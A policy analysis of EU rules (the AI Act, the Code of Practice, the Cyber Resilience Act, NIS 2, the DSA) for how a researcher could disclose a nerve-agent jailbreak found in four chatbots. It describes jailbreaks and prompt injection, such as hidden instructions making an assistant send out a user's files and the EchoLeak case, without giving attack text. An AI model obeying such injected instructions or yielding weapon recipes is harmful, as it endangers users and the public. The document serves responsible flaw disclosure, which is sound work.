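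The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026. It has 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Members who would readily understand the researcher's finding include Bengio and Samwald, who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter; Herbosch, who argued that the Hugging Face breach was reportable; and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research.

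An alert must include:

- a point of contact at the model's provider
- a description of the facts and the panel's reasons for the alert
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A majority of all panel members must support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. The Office can close the alert without acting, or it can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model or request measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

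The panel can also alert the AI Office to a model that meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. If the panel thought the start-up's model was as capable as the other three despite its smaller training run, an alert could lead the Commission to designate it. The start-up would then have to meet the duties in Article 55 (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

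The researcher has no formal way to submit anything to the panel. The secure interface that the regulation requires is for the panel to send its own alerts to the AI Office. The panel may hold thematic hearings to gather evidence from stakeholders if at least three members request one and the chair agrees. But the Commission has to publish the participants and conclusions, so a hearing is suitable for discussing how well safeguards work in general but not for disclosing a jailbreak that still works.

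She could email a member of the panel. Most of the experts work at universities, and the regulation lets members start preparing an alert on their own initiative at any time. No rule prevents them from using an outsider's evidence, but they don't have to reply, and a member she convinced would still need the support of 30 colleagues. The panel could check her claims against the provider's records if at least a third of its members authorised a request for information and the AI Office decided to send it.

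No alert appears to have become public by early November 2026. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October, partly about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential information, but does not mention alerts by name. The panel could therefore have issued an alert without the public knowing.

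Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission expected to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained its enforcement powers. The panel existed for only the last two months of that year.

### An ordinary letter

The researcher can also send the AI Office an ordinary letter or email. Article 89(1) allows the office to "take the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply with the Act and follow the Code. The article doesn't restrict where the office gets its information, and the Commission doesn't need a formal complaint to question a company. A letter can describe a flaw without alleging a breach, and the writer doesn't have to be a company or an insider.

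A letter gives the researcher no right to an investigation, because Article 89(1) only sets out what the AI Office *may* do. She does have a right to an answer, which Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees to everyone who writes to an EU institution in one of the treaty languages. The Commission's code of good administrative behaviour aims for a reply within 15 working days. If she hears nothing, she can complain to the European Ombudsman. But an acknowledgement would count as an answer, and the AI Office has only around 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express.

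Her letter will be easier to act on if it identifies the version of each model, how often the jailbreak works, what it produces and when she told each company. She should also mention if a company has ignored her, because that is evidence about how the company manages risk. Ordinary email isn't secure enough for a working nerve-agent jailbreak, so she would do better to leave out the jailbreak's text and ask for a secure way to send it. If the AI Office passed her finding on, OpenAI and xAI would have to take it into account under the Code. The letter would not protect her from retaliation by either company.

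A letter is probably also her best option if the jailbreak has already hurt someone. Measure 9.1 of the Code anticipates direct channels for third parties to report serious incidents, but the Commission does not appear to have opened one. If she learned that a criminal had used her jailbreak and a victim had died, she should tell OpenAI as well. The company would then have reason to suspect that its model was involved, and its ten days to report the death to the AI Office would probably start when it read her message.

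## What would a separate flaw-reporting system add, and why does the Code not have one?

The researcher has to send five messages to warn all four companies and the AI Office about one jailbreak, and she has to find each address herself. If she leaves out a company, the EU rules don't oblige the others to tell it. Several groups of researchers have proposed a separate flaw-reporting system, in which she would write one report and everyone affected would receive it.

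*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a standard template for reports, a safe harbour for people who test in good faith, and coordination centres that pass each report on. A centre would tag each report, and organisations would subscribe to the tags that concern them. Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency to "Impacts: Cybersecurity". If the AI Office subscribed to a tag for chemical weapons, it would learn about the nerve-agent jailbreak even if the researcher had never heard of the office.

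### One report for many recipients

Part of this system already exists as a prototype. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source reporting form with a public demonstration version. The researcher first answers a few questions that classify her finding, and her answers determine which further questions she sees. The form has 17 to 30 fields, only six of them compulsory. It produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download the report and send it herself, in which case the system stores nothing, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and public databases at once.

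Before designing the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing ones, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had little in common. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while one from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has 53. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, and eight of the organisations coordinate with others after receiving a report. Google sorts prompt attacks into four categories and accepts reports of only three in its vulnerability programme. Even experienced AI researchers often didn't know where to send a finding, which Longpre and colleagues consider one reason many jailbreaks end up on social media.

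They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, but people who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers said they needed to know the version, the route of access and the user's location, but most existing forms only ask for the model's name. The name "Claude", for example, covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. The extra details would also help the AI Office, because they can show whether a flaw is in a model or in the product around it.

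The system's definitions are much broader than the Act's. A flaw is anything that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A jailbreak that only produces obscene poems would count if the company forbids such poems. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations", so if a user made the jailbreak work, that could be an incident even if it hurt nobody.

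Longpre and colleagues partly take their definition of a flaw from an earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025). They also cite it for the complaint that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable.

FLARE-AI can deliver a report, but it can't make anyone act on it or stop a company from closing the researcher's account. Its reach also depends on who takes part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google worked on the system, as did the OECD and CERT, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Meta contributed one expert. The organisations consulted included neither xAI nor any EU body. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the AI Act as a sign that governments are starting to require incident reports, but that article covers high-risk systems, not the models behind the researcher's four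 chatbots.

### Earlier proposals

The idea of a single route for reporting flaws comes from computer security, which has practised coordinated vulnerability disclosure for about 30 years. The person who finds a weakness tells the software's maker first, and the public learns of it after the maker has had time to fix it. Shared infrastructure makes this easier. MITRE manages a catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability a number, so that people know they are discussing the same one, and a common scoring system rates its severity.

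*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes an equivalent process for flaws in machine-learning models, including flaws unrelated to security. It also acknowledges that the effects of such flaws are hard to evaluate and that the existing infrastructure has no precedent for them.

A month later, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) addressed the risks to testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to commit voluntarily to two protections. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research that follows a company's disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension.

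Misusers could claim to be researchers. The 2024 paper therefore suggests that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a research account, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The Code's promise of non-retaliation probably doesn't cover our researcher, because OpenAI never selected her as an evaluator, but under the first option her own university could have vouched for her.

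The paper warns that fear might lead researchers to study milder attacks, because they are unsure how companies would react, or to share their findings only with close contacts. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote both the safe-harbour paper and *FLARE-AI*, was also a vice-chair of the working group that drafted the Code's rules on transparency and copyright. Other working groups drafted the rules on safety.

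### What the incident rules leave out

Compared with these proposals, the EU's rules on serious incidents have five gaps:

- A flaw that hasn't hurt anyone requires no incident report, however dangerous it is. FLARE-AI accepts such flaws on the same form as incidents.
- A company owes the person who reports a flaw nothing, not even an acknowledgement. In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues observed that the likelihood of a response varies "dramatically by company".
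- No company has to warn another one whose model has the same flaw. A coordination centre would do this as a matter of routine.
- There is no public record of known flaws. Incident reports go to the authorities, and signatories publish at most a summary of their Model Reports.
- Models below the systemic-risk class are outside Article 55. FLARE-AI accepts reports about any AI system.

For the researcher's jailbreak, the lack of sharing between companies may be the most serious gap. Even if OpenAI blocks her text within a day, the start-up's chatbot would still respond to it with the same instructions for making a nerve agent.

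### How the Code changed from draft to draft

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote four versions of the Code between November 2024 and July 2025. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first on 14 November. One of that draft's many open questions for stakeholders was when "research safe harbors and vulnerability reporting" would be appropriate ways to support independent testing. A month later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* proposed a safe harbour, but none of its 21 commitments was devoted to reporting vulnerabilities or flaws.

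The chairs explained many of their changes in notes beside the text of the second and third drafts, but they didn't discuss a separate system for flaws in their notes on external assessment and incident reporting. It therefore isn't clear whether they considered one and rejected it. The drafts do show how the measures closest to such a system changed.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
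|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | "without undue delay" | No fixed deadlines; a list of what to report | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Same deadlines; reasonable suspicion is enough for every kind of harm |
| Near misses | Companies set up processes to report them | Companies "are encouraged" to report them | Only "known near-misses" that preceded a similar serious incident | "data on near misses" connected with a serious incident; also a reason to reassess risks |
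| Outsiders' access after release | "meaningful independent testing", as appropriate | "secure and non-restrictive access" | A research programme with free credits | Free access for "an adequate number" of evaluators, with an exemption |
| Safe harbour | "assurances of non-retaliation", as an example | "a so-called safe harbour regime" | "a legal and technical safe harbour regime", with four conditions | No "legal or technical retaliation", with five conditions |
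| Disclosure procedure | None | Publication after 60 days, as a possible indicator | A wait of "at most 30 days", with an exception | A wait of up to 30 business days, with an exception |

Incident reporting became stricter. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs explained that they had adapted the rules for high-risk systems in Article 73 because stakeholders wanted clearer timelines. The time companies must keep their records rose from 12 months to 36 months and finally to five years. In the second and third drafts, helping third parties to report serious incidents was only an example of what a company might do. In the final text by Samwald and colleagues, signatories "will" do it, although they need only tell people about channels that already exist.

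Under the first draft of the Code, companies would have set up processes to report "serious incidents and near-misses" to the AI Office. The chairs then noticed that the detailed measure mentioned near misses but the commitment above it did not. They fixed the mismatch by making near-miss reports optional, and didn't explain why they chose that over adding near misses to the commitment. The final Code gave near misses some weight again by listing them among the reasons for a company to reassess its risk management.

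The first draft also contained a measure that came closer to a duty to report flaws than anything in the final Code. A company would have had to notify the AI Office if it had "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise", even if there had been no harm or near miss. A jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for a nerve agent could well have met the test, at least if the company couldn't fix it quickly. The drafters asked stakeholders what would count as a strong reason.

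In the second draft, the commitment on notifications still mentioned "substantial systemic risks where appropriate", but none of the measures under it specified when or how to report them. The third draft dropped those words too. The accompanying note explains some changes to the commitment and describes the rest as "streamlining". Dropping the wording may have been the most important loss for outside researchers, because a company that received a credible warning would have had to consider whether to pass it on.

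A second route to the AI Office also narrowed. The second draft required companies to include in their Model Reports any report that external assessors sent them on risks found after a model's release. Some stakeholders objected that this would create unnecessary paperwork. The third draft let companies report consolidated results instead, and the final Code requires only that they include available reports from evaluators who tested a model before release. The second draft's rule probably wouldn't have covered an uninvited researcher, but it would have let the AI Office read the assessors' own reports.

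The changes to access were mixed. Stakeholders objected to the words "non-restrictive access", so the chairs clarified in the third draft that access through a programming interface was enough and that companies could be more selective about who tests their more sensitive models. The final version added access to a model's written-out reasoning, but also exempted models that are as safe as an approved reference model. The third draft barred companies from storing and analysing assessors' test inputs and outputs without permission. The final version allows this if the purpose is to assess or reduce systemic risk.

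The final Code drops the phrase "safe harbour" from the relevant measure but keeps nearly the same promise not to retaliate as the third draft. It adds the condition that evaluators must not endanger the public, and it relaxes the condition on user data, which had required the user's explicit consent. External assessment had its own commitment in the second and third drafts, but the final Code puts the rules for testing after release, including this promise, in Measure 3.5, on post-market monitoring.

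The limit on how long companies could control publication fell from 60 days to 30 and then rose to 30 business days. The 60-day limit was tentative, since it appeared only in a list of "potential" performance indicators. The third draft dropped all such indicators.

### What stakeholders asked for

The drafters received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They summarised the responses by theme and seldom identified who had asked for what, so the summaries don't show what independent researchers wanted as a group. None of the summaries on external assessment or incident reporting mentions a request for a separate flaw-reporting system, though the more than a thousand submissions may well have included one.

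Model providers were mainly worried about external testing before release. They told the chairs that the field of outside assessors was immature, that a strict duty could turn into a requirement for prior approval, and that such testing might be unnecessary and onerous. Other stakeholders strongly supported mandatory external testing. The chairs responded by specifying when providers would need an outside assessor.

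Testing after release was less controversial at first. The chairs wrote that "few respondents objected" to the first draft's version, which was vague and left most details to companies. More objections came after the second draft spelled out what companies would have to provide.

Respondents broadly agreed that the Code should cover serious incidents. Some objected to a passage in the second draft under which companies would focus on incidents that were "more feasible to identify", a category that excluded breaches of fundamental rights. The third draft omits the passage. Civil-society organisations and small companies also wanted the Code to mention the EU's whistleblowing directive.

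Bounty companies had a commercial interest in the outcome. HackerOne sells bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure programmes, and Anthropic uses its platform to receive vulnerability reports. Booth and Woolslayer, who work for HackerOne, write in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that the company recommended red teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bounties in its comments on the drafts. They are pleased with the result and describe these practices as "no longer optional", which overstates what the Code requires. The Code lists bounties only as an example of how to monitor a model's behaviour, and its firmer provision on them concerns network security. By their account, HackerOne asked for programmes that individual companies run, which is much of what it sells. They don't mention a central body that would pass reports between competitors.

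### The case for reporting only incidents

A defender of the Code can point out that Article 55 requires companies to report "serious incidents" and doesn't mention flaws. The Code is supposed to explain how to comply with the Act, so it has little room to add new duties. The chairs applied this reasoning in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* when they removed a requirement to document how many people use a model, partly because it was "not required by the AI Act".

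But Article 55 covers more than incident reporting. Article 55(1)(b) also requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks. When stakeholders complained that the whistleblowing directive didn't apply to providers with fewer than 50 employees, the chairs derived from that provision what they called a "modest" requirement not to retaliate against workers who report risks. If that provision can support a non-retaliation requirement, it can also support a requirement to have an inbox for jailbreak reports.

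External testing is a similar case. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* noted that the Act did not provide for the first draft's external audits. The chairs relied on their reading of a recital, and the final Code kept a narrower version of the requirement.

This reply works for only some parts of a flaw-reporting system. Receiving and checking warnings is a natural part of assessing one's own risks. It is harder to argue that OpenAI must warn xAI, or contribute to a public register, to manage the risks of OpenAI's own model. Article 55 does not cover models below the systemic-risk class. So the Code could have required signatories to open a channel for flaw reports, but a complete system would probably need new legislation.

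A more practical objection is that there could be too many reports. People constantly find new ways around chatbots' safeguards, many of them trivial or nearly identical. If companies had to forward every one, the AI Office's staff of around 125 could spend their time reading about trivial flaws. Serious incidents are much easier to recognise, because people rarely dispute whether a death or a power cut has happened. Ranking flaws is difficult even for specialists. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that a severity rating has to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society, and a single score can easily hide that difference.

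However, the AI Office needs only a threshold, not a precise ranking of every flaw, and the Code already provides a basis for one. Signatories must define measurable tiers of systemic risk and explain why their safeguards make each risk acceptable. A company could report only flaws that outsiders can reproduce and that defeat a safeguard this explanation relies on. The nerve-agent jailbreak would meet this test, but the limericks wouldn't. Companies would do most of the sorting, and the AI Office could ask for a sample of the rejected reports to check that they were sorting honestly. Even this system would take up the time of experts in chemistry or cybersecurity, so the threshold would have to be high.

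The danger of spreading harmful knowledge is harder to deal with. A report that lets OpenAI's engineers reproduce the jailbreak would let a poisoner reproduce it too. Each additional recipient could leak the report, and a central database of unfixed jailbreaks would be a valuable target for theft.

A coordinator could reduce this risk by first sending out a short notice that identifies the affected models and the type of harm, then giving the full text only to people who can fix the flaw and keep the text secure. Sexual images of children pose a similar problem, because someone who attaches one as evidence may commit a crime. The FLARE-AI form explains how to report these cases, which only one of the 12 existing forms did. Keeping reports within a single company also carries some risk, since a researcher who gets no answer may post the jailbreak online.

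Still, some flaws have no quick fix. If a jailbreak works on almost every model and nobody knows how to block it, telling fifty small developers about it could do more harm than good. A sensible system would let its coordinator withhold a report from companies that can't act on it, even though that weakens its promise to inform everyone affected.

### The case for a duty to deal with flaws

The main argument against relying on incident reports is that they come too late. After the researcher's October email, OpenAI would not have to file an incident report until someone had used the jailbreak to poison people. For risks as severe as chemical attacks or the loss of human control over a model, a rule that applies only after the first disaster is little use as a warning.

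The Code's monitoring and reassessment duties apply before harm occurs, which makes the Code considerably better than it would be with its incident rules alone.

The weakness is that these duties all depend on the company's judgement of whether a finding matters. If a company wrongly decides not to report an incident, there is often outside evidence, such as hospital records or a police investigation, but if it wrongly dismisses a flaw, the only evidence may be an email from a researcher the AI Office has never heard of. A duty to keep records of outsiders' reports is therefore more important for flaws than for incidents, but the Code doesn't clearly impose one.

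A company might also argue that Article 55(1)(b) leaves it free to choose how to assess its risks. A company that employs a hundred people to attack its own models may expect to learn little from outsiders. Research that Longpre and colleagues collected in 2024 gives some reason to doubt this. Although the developers had safety teams, outside researchers had found that models' safeguards were vulnerable to prompts in languages with little training data. Others had shown that customers could remove safeguards undetected through the developers' own fine-tuning services. Outsiders bring different languages and expertise, and there are many more of them than there are people on a company's safety team.

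These arguments support a smaller reform than the full system that researchers have proposed. The Code could extend its secure channel for security issues to cover dangerous failures of a model's safeguards. It could also require signatories to acknowledge each credible report, record what they did about it, and summarise these records in their Model Reports. Companies would not have to publish jailbreaks or send the AI Office every complaint. This reform would not help with the start-up's model, and companies would still choose whether to share flaws with each other.

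Even a reform of this size would need the companies' consent. Under the third draft's preamble, the AI Office may encourage updates to the Code "without prejudice to the need for Signatories to sign such updates". Because the Code is voluntary, a company that doesn't want an inbox for jailbreak reports could decline to sign that part.

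## Do other EU laws cover reports of model flaws?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) will soon require many companies to accept reports of security weaknesses from outsiders and fix them. It covers phone apps, routers, smart door locks and most other software and hardware that connects to a device or network. The CRA can help the researcher only if the chatbot she tested counts as one of these products and her jailbreak counts as a "vulnerability".

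### What the Cyber Resilience Act gives outsiders

The CRA places most of its duties on the manufacturer, the company that develops a product and markets it under its own name. Many of these duties do not apply yet.

| Duty or right | Where | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer reports vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting | Article 14 | 11 September 2026 |
| It has a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure and enforces it | Article 13(8), Annex I | 11 December 2027 |
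| It provides a contact for reports of vulnerabilities | Article 13(17), Annex I | 11 December 2027 |
| It documents vulnerabilities and relevant information from third parties | Article 13(7) | 11 December 2027 |
| It reports a vulnerable component to whoever makes or maintains it | Article 13(6) | 11 December 2027 |
| Anyone may report vulnerabilities and near misses to the authorities | Article 15 | 11 December 2027 |

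The CRA duties that start in December 2027 go well beyond the Code. A manufacturer must have procedures for potential vulnerabilities "reported from internal or external sources", so it can't disregard a report because it came from outside the company. It must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, once an update is available, normally publish a description of what it fixed. Its contact point for users may not consist only of automated tools, such as a chatbot. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities, not the AI Office, enforce the CRA.

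A product already on the market in December 2027 is exempt from these duties until its manufacturer substantially modifies it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's final guidance on the CRA, a software update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification if it neither changes the product's purpose nor introduces new security risks. An update that lets a chatbot app send emails on its user's behalf might well count.

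The reporting duty in Article 14 already applies, even to older products. It covers "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning those for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used them without the system owner's permission. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, add the details it has within 72 hours, and send a final report within two weeks after a fix becomes available. These reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Unlike a serious incident under the AI Act, an exploited vulnerability doesn't have to cause a listed kind of harm to be reportable. The researcher's own testing doesn't trigger the duty, because she isn't malicious, but her email could if it included reliable evidence that criminals were already exploiting the vulnerability.

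According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission's guidance says the 24 hours start when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. But the same guide notes that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. As with the Code's incident reports, officials may be unable to tell from the form whether an outsider had warned the company weeks earlier.

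Article 15 comes closest to what the researcher needs. Any person may report a vulnerability, a cyber threat, an incident or a near miss to a national CSIRT or to ENISA, even if nobody has exploited the weakness. The recipients must keep the information confidential, and the "mere act of notification" may not increase the person's liability. This protection doesn't extend to the testing she did before reporting. If she reports a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. The CSIRT may process manufacturers' mandatory reports before hers.

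She can't use this route yet. It doesn't legally start until 2027, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirmed in October 2026 that the platform accepts only mandatory reports, with voluntary ones to follow "in a future phase".

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The CRA defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that "can be exploited by a cyber threat". The term "cyber threat" comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, where it covers any potential event or action that could "adversely impact network and information systems, the users of such systems and other persons". Read literally, this includes a poisoning with a recipe from a chatbot, because the poisoner exploits a flaw in the product to harm other persons, and on that reading the nerve-agent jailbreak is a vulnerability.

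But the literal reading is too broad. It would mean that a map app has a vulnerability if burglars could use it to plan their route. The CRA's security requirements also point to a narrower meaning. They deal with unauthorised access, the confidentiality and integrity of data, and whether a product keeps working, and none of them limits what a product may tell its user. One requires manufacturers to protect data and commands against manipulation "not authorised by the user", but a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is the user and has authorised her own prompt.

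Under Article 11 of the CRA, the EU's general product safety law applies to risks that the CRA doesn't cover. That law lets consumers report dangerous products to the Commission through the Safety Gate website, but lawyers dispute how far the law covers software sold on its own. It also protects consumers from the products they use, so it fits a chatbot that encourages self-harm better than one that helps a user poison someone else.

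A prompt injection is much easier to classify. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and an AI assistant that reads the text follows them instead of the user's. If the assistant then sends the user's files to the attacker, it has exposed confidential data by following commands the user never authorised. The security industry already treats such flaws as vulnerabilities. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a number in MITRE's vulnerability catalogue to EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in its Copilot assistant.

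A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write malware falls between these cases. It threatens the security of computer systems, which is the CRA's subject, but those systems belong to somebody else. One of the CRA's security requirements does extend beyond the product itself. Manufacturers must minimise the product's negative impact on the "availability of services provided by other devices or networks". That requirement would fit an AI agent that strangers can trick into flooding a hospital's servers, but it is a stretch to apply it to a chatbot that only writes the code.

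The best argument for a broader reading comes from the AI Act. Its Article 15, on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, lists "AI specific vulnerabilities" that include inputs designed to make a model err. The CRA refers to that article and treats high-risk systems that meet the CRA's requirements as also meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. So EU legislators regard some adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity problem. However, Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which poorly describes a chatbot's own user, and it applies to systems such as hiring tools rather than ordinary chatbots.

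The European Commission has so far left open how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act relate. The March draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) mentions the question only as a possible subject for later guidance. The Commission published the final version in July and still envisaged further guidance for manufacturers subject to several product laws, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Until the Commission issues that guidance, the better view is that a jailbreak is a vulnerability if it lets an attacker reach data or take control of an agent, but not if it only extracts forbidden text.

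### An app, a website and a set of weights

Whether the CRA applies also depends on how a company supplies its model.

Suppose the start-up offers an app that runs a small model on the user's phone. The app is a product because people install and run it on their own devices. The model is part of the app, so a weakness in the model is a weakness in the product. If a malicious text message could make the app reveal the user's photos, that would be a vulnerability, and the start-up would have to fix it. A jailbreak for nerve-agent instructions probably wouldn't be a vulnerability. Even if it were, Article 14 would seldom require a report, because a criminal who jailbreaks the model on his own phone owns the system and so has the owner's permission.

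Most chatbot apps rely on a model that runs on remote servers. ChatGPT's phone app, for example, sends prompts to OpenAI's servers. The CRA covers such "remote data processing" if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design. ChatGPT's app can't answer a question without the model, and OpenAI built both, so the model seems to count as part of the product. A recital gives a very similar example, a mobile app that depends on a service from its own manufacturer.

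This would bring some of the most capable models under the CRA, although only as far as the app needs them. Cloud services that someone else develops outside the manufacturer's responsibility are not part of the product. If the Danish start-up's pharmacy chatbot were an app, the model behind it could therefore be covered in OpenAI's app but not in the start-up's, because OpenAI designed the model.

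Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the final guidance, software that runs remotely and that people merely access is not a product unless it supports the functions of one. If a company offers its chatbot only through a web browser, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) doesn't apply, so no flaw in the chatbot counts as a vulnerability under that law, even one that leaks customers' files. Many companies offer the same model through a website and an app. A researcher who finds a prompt injection in the browser version should therefore check whether it also works in the phone app, because the manufacturer's duties may depend on that.

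**Open weights.** Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.3 for anyone to download. It is doubtful whether weights count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines software as "computer code". According to the Commission's draft guidance, this generally means machine code or source code, but weights are long lists of numbers that a separate program reads. However, developers usually publish weights together with the code needed to run them, and it would be odd if the law covered that short program but not the numbers that determine almost everything it does.

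The CRA also requires that the developer supply the product in the course of a commercial activity. Open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise falls outside the CRA, and sharing open-source code in a public repository generally doesn't place it on the market, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Software counts as open-source under the CRA only if its licence lets people use, modify and redistribute it freely. Meta may not be able to rely on these exceptions for Llama, because the Llama licence restricts some uses and requires the largest companies to ask for permission. Even then, someone would have to show that Meta supplies Llama commercially. Free distribution can be commercial if the company intends to make money another way, for example from services on the same platform.

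The idea of a jailbreak makes little sense when users have the model's weights and can retrain it until it no longer refuses. Meta also cannot force a fix onto copies that people have already downloaded. But some flaws in published models are plainly vulnerabilities. For example, certain older file formats for weights can carry a hidden program that runs when someone opens the file.

A company that builds open weights into a commercial product takes on the manufacturer's duties for that product. It must choose its components with due diligence, handle their vulnerabilities and, from December 2027, report those vulnerabilities to the components' maintainers. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the company needn't report a vulnerability if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it. This duty partly fills a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't provide for warnings between companies. If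 the weights count as a component, a firm that found a prompt injection vulnerability in Llama would have to tell Meta, but not competitors that use the same weights.

### A national coordinator for every kind of service

The NIS 2 Directive fills part of the gap for chatbots used in a browser. Article 12 requires each member state to designate a computer security incident response team (CSIRT) as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator acts as a trusted intermediary between the person who finds a weakness and the company that can fix it. If either side asks, it identifies and contacts the companies concerned, helps the finder, and negotiates when she may publish. It also manages vulnerabilities that affect several companies, so the researcher could reach all four chatbot providers with one message.

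Member states must let people report vulnerabilities anonymously, and the coordinator must ensure "diligent follow-up action". If a vulnerability could have a significant impact in several countries, their coordinators should cooperate where appropriate. Member states had to put the right to report into national law by October 2024, though many missed the deadline. Article 15 of the CRA, by contrast, applies only from 2027.

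The directive covers weaknesses in digital services as well as products, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot runs in an app or a browser. But it uses the same definition of a cyber threat as the CRA, so the nerve-agent jailbreak raises the same doubt. A coordinator could still forward the report, because Article 12 doesn't forbid passing on other kinds of flaws. But the researcher couldn't insist on it, and a team that deals with network security might not know how to judge a recipe for a nerve agent.

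Article 12 does not let a coordinator force a company to reply or fix anything, and it does not protect the researcher from a lawsuit or prosecution. One of the directive's recitals encourages governments to adopt guidelines on not prosecuting security researchers.

Article 12 also created a European vulnerability database, which ENISA opened in May 2025. It lists publicly known vulnerabilities, the products or services they affect, their severity and any available patches. Under the CRA, ENISA will add a reported vulnerability once a fix is available and the manufacturer agrees. The database comes close to the public register that AI researchers have asked for, but it is designed for flaws like EchoLeak, which a manufacturer can patch and then describe safely.

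The AI Office might not hear about any of these reports. Under the CRA, notifications go to national CSIRTs, ENISA and national market surveillance authorities, and the rules on forwarding them don't mention the AI Office. Irish cybersecurity officials and ENISA could therefore know about a prompt injection in ChatGPT before the AI Office, which supervises OpenAI's model, learns of it.

### Researchers' access under the Digital Services Act

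The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines. It places extra duties on those that the Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives vetted researchers access to these companies' internal data to study systemic risks. Researchers apply through a national authority and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure.

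Such data could show how often people jailbreak a chatbot and what they do with it. Article 40 gives researchers a right to receive information, but it doesn't give them a way to report a flaw or entitle them to a version of the model without safeguards.

It also applies only to designated services. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million average monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. In October 2025, the Commission confirmed it was assessing whether to designate ChatGPT, but at the end of the year its list of designated services included no standalone chatbot.

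A chatbot can come under the DSA as part of a larger platform. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over the risks of integrating xAI's Grok, including sexual deepfakes. Because Grok is built into X, a flaw in the chatbot can become evidence in a DSA case. A researcher could send the Commission such evidence, but the DSA's Article 40 doesn't oblige anyone to act on it.

### The plan for a single entry point

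A company that suffers a cyberattack may have to report it under several EU laws. In November 2025, the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, a single entry point where companies could file these reports once. ENISA would run the entry point, which would build on the CRA's reporting platform and send each report to the right authorities. The proposal covers incidents under NIS 2, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules for banks' digital security, among others. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it before it becomes law.

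The proposed list does not include reports of serious incidents under Article 55 of the AI Act, so providers of models with systemic risk would still send those directly to the AI Office. Addleshaw Goddard advises companies to align their CRA reporting procedures with those for NIS 2 and the GDPR, to avoid sending inconsistent notifications about the same event.

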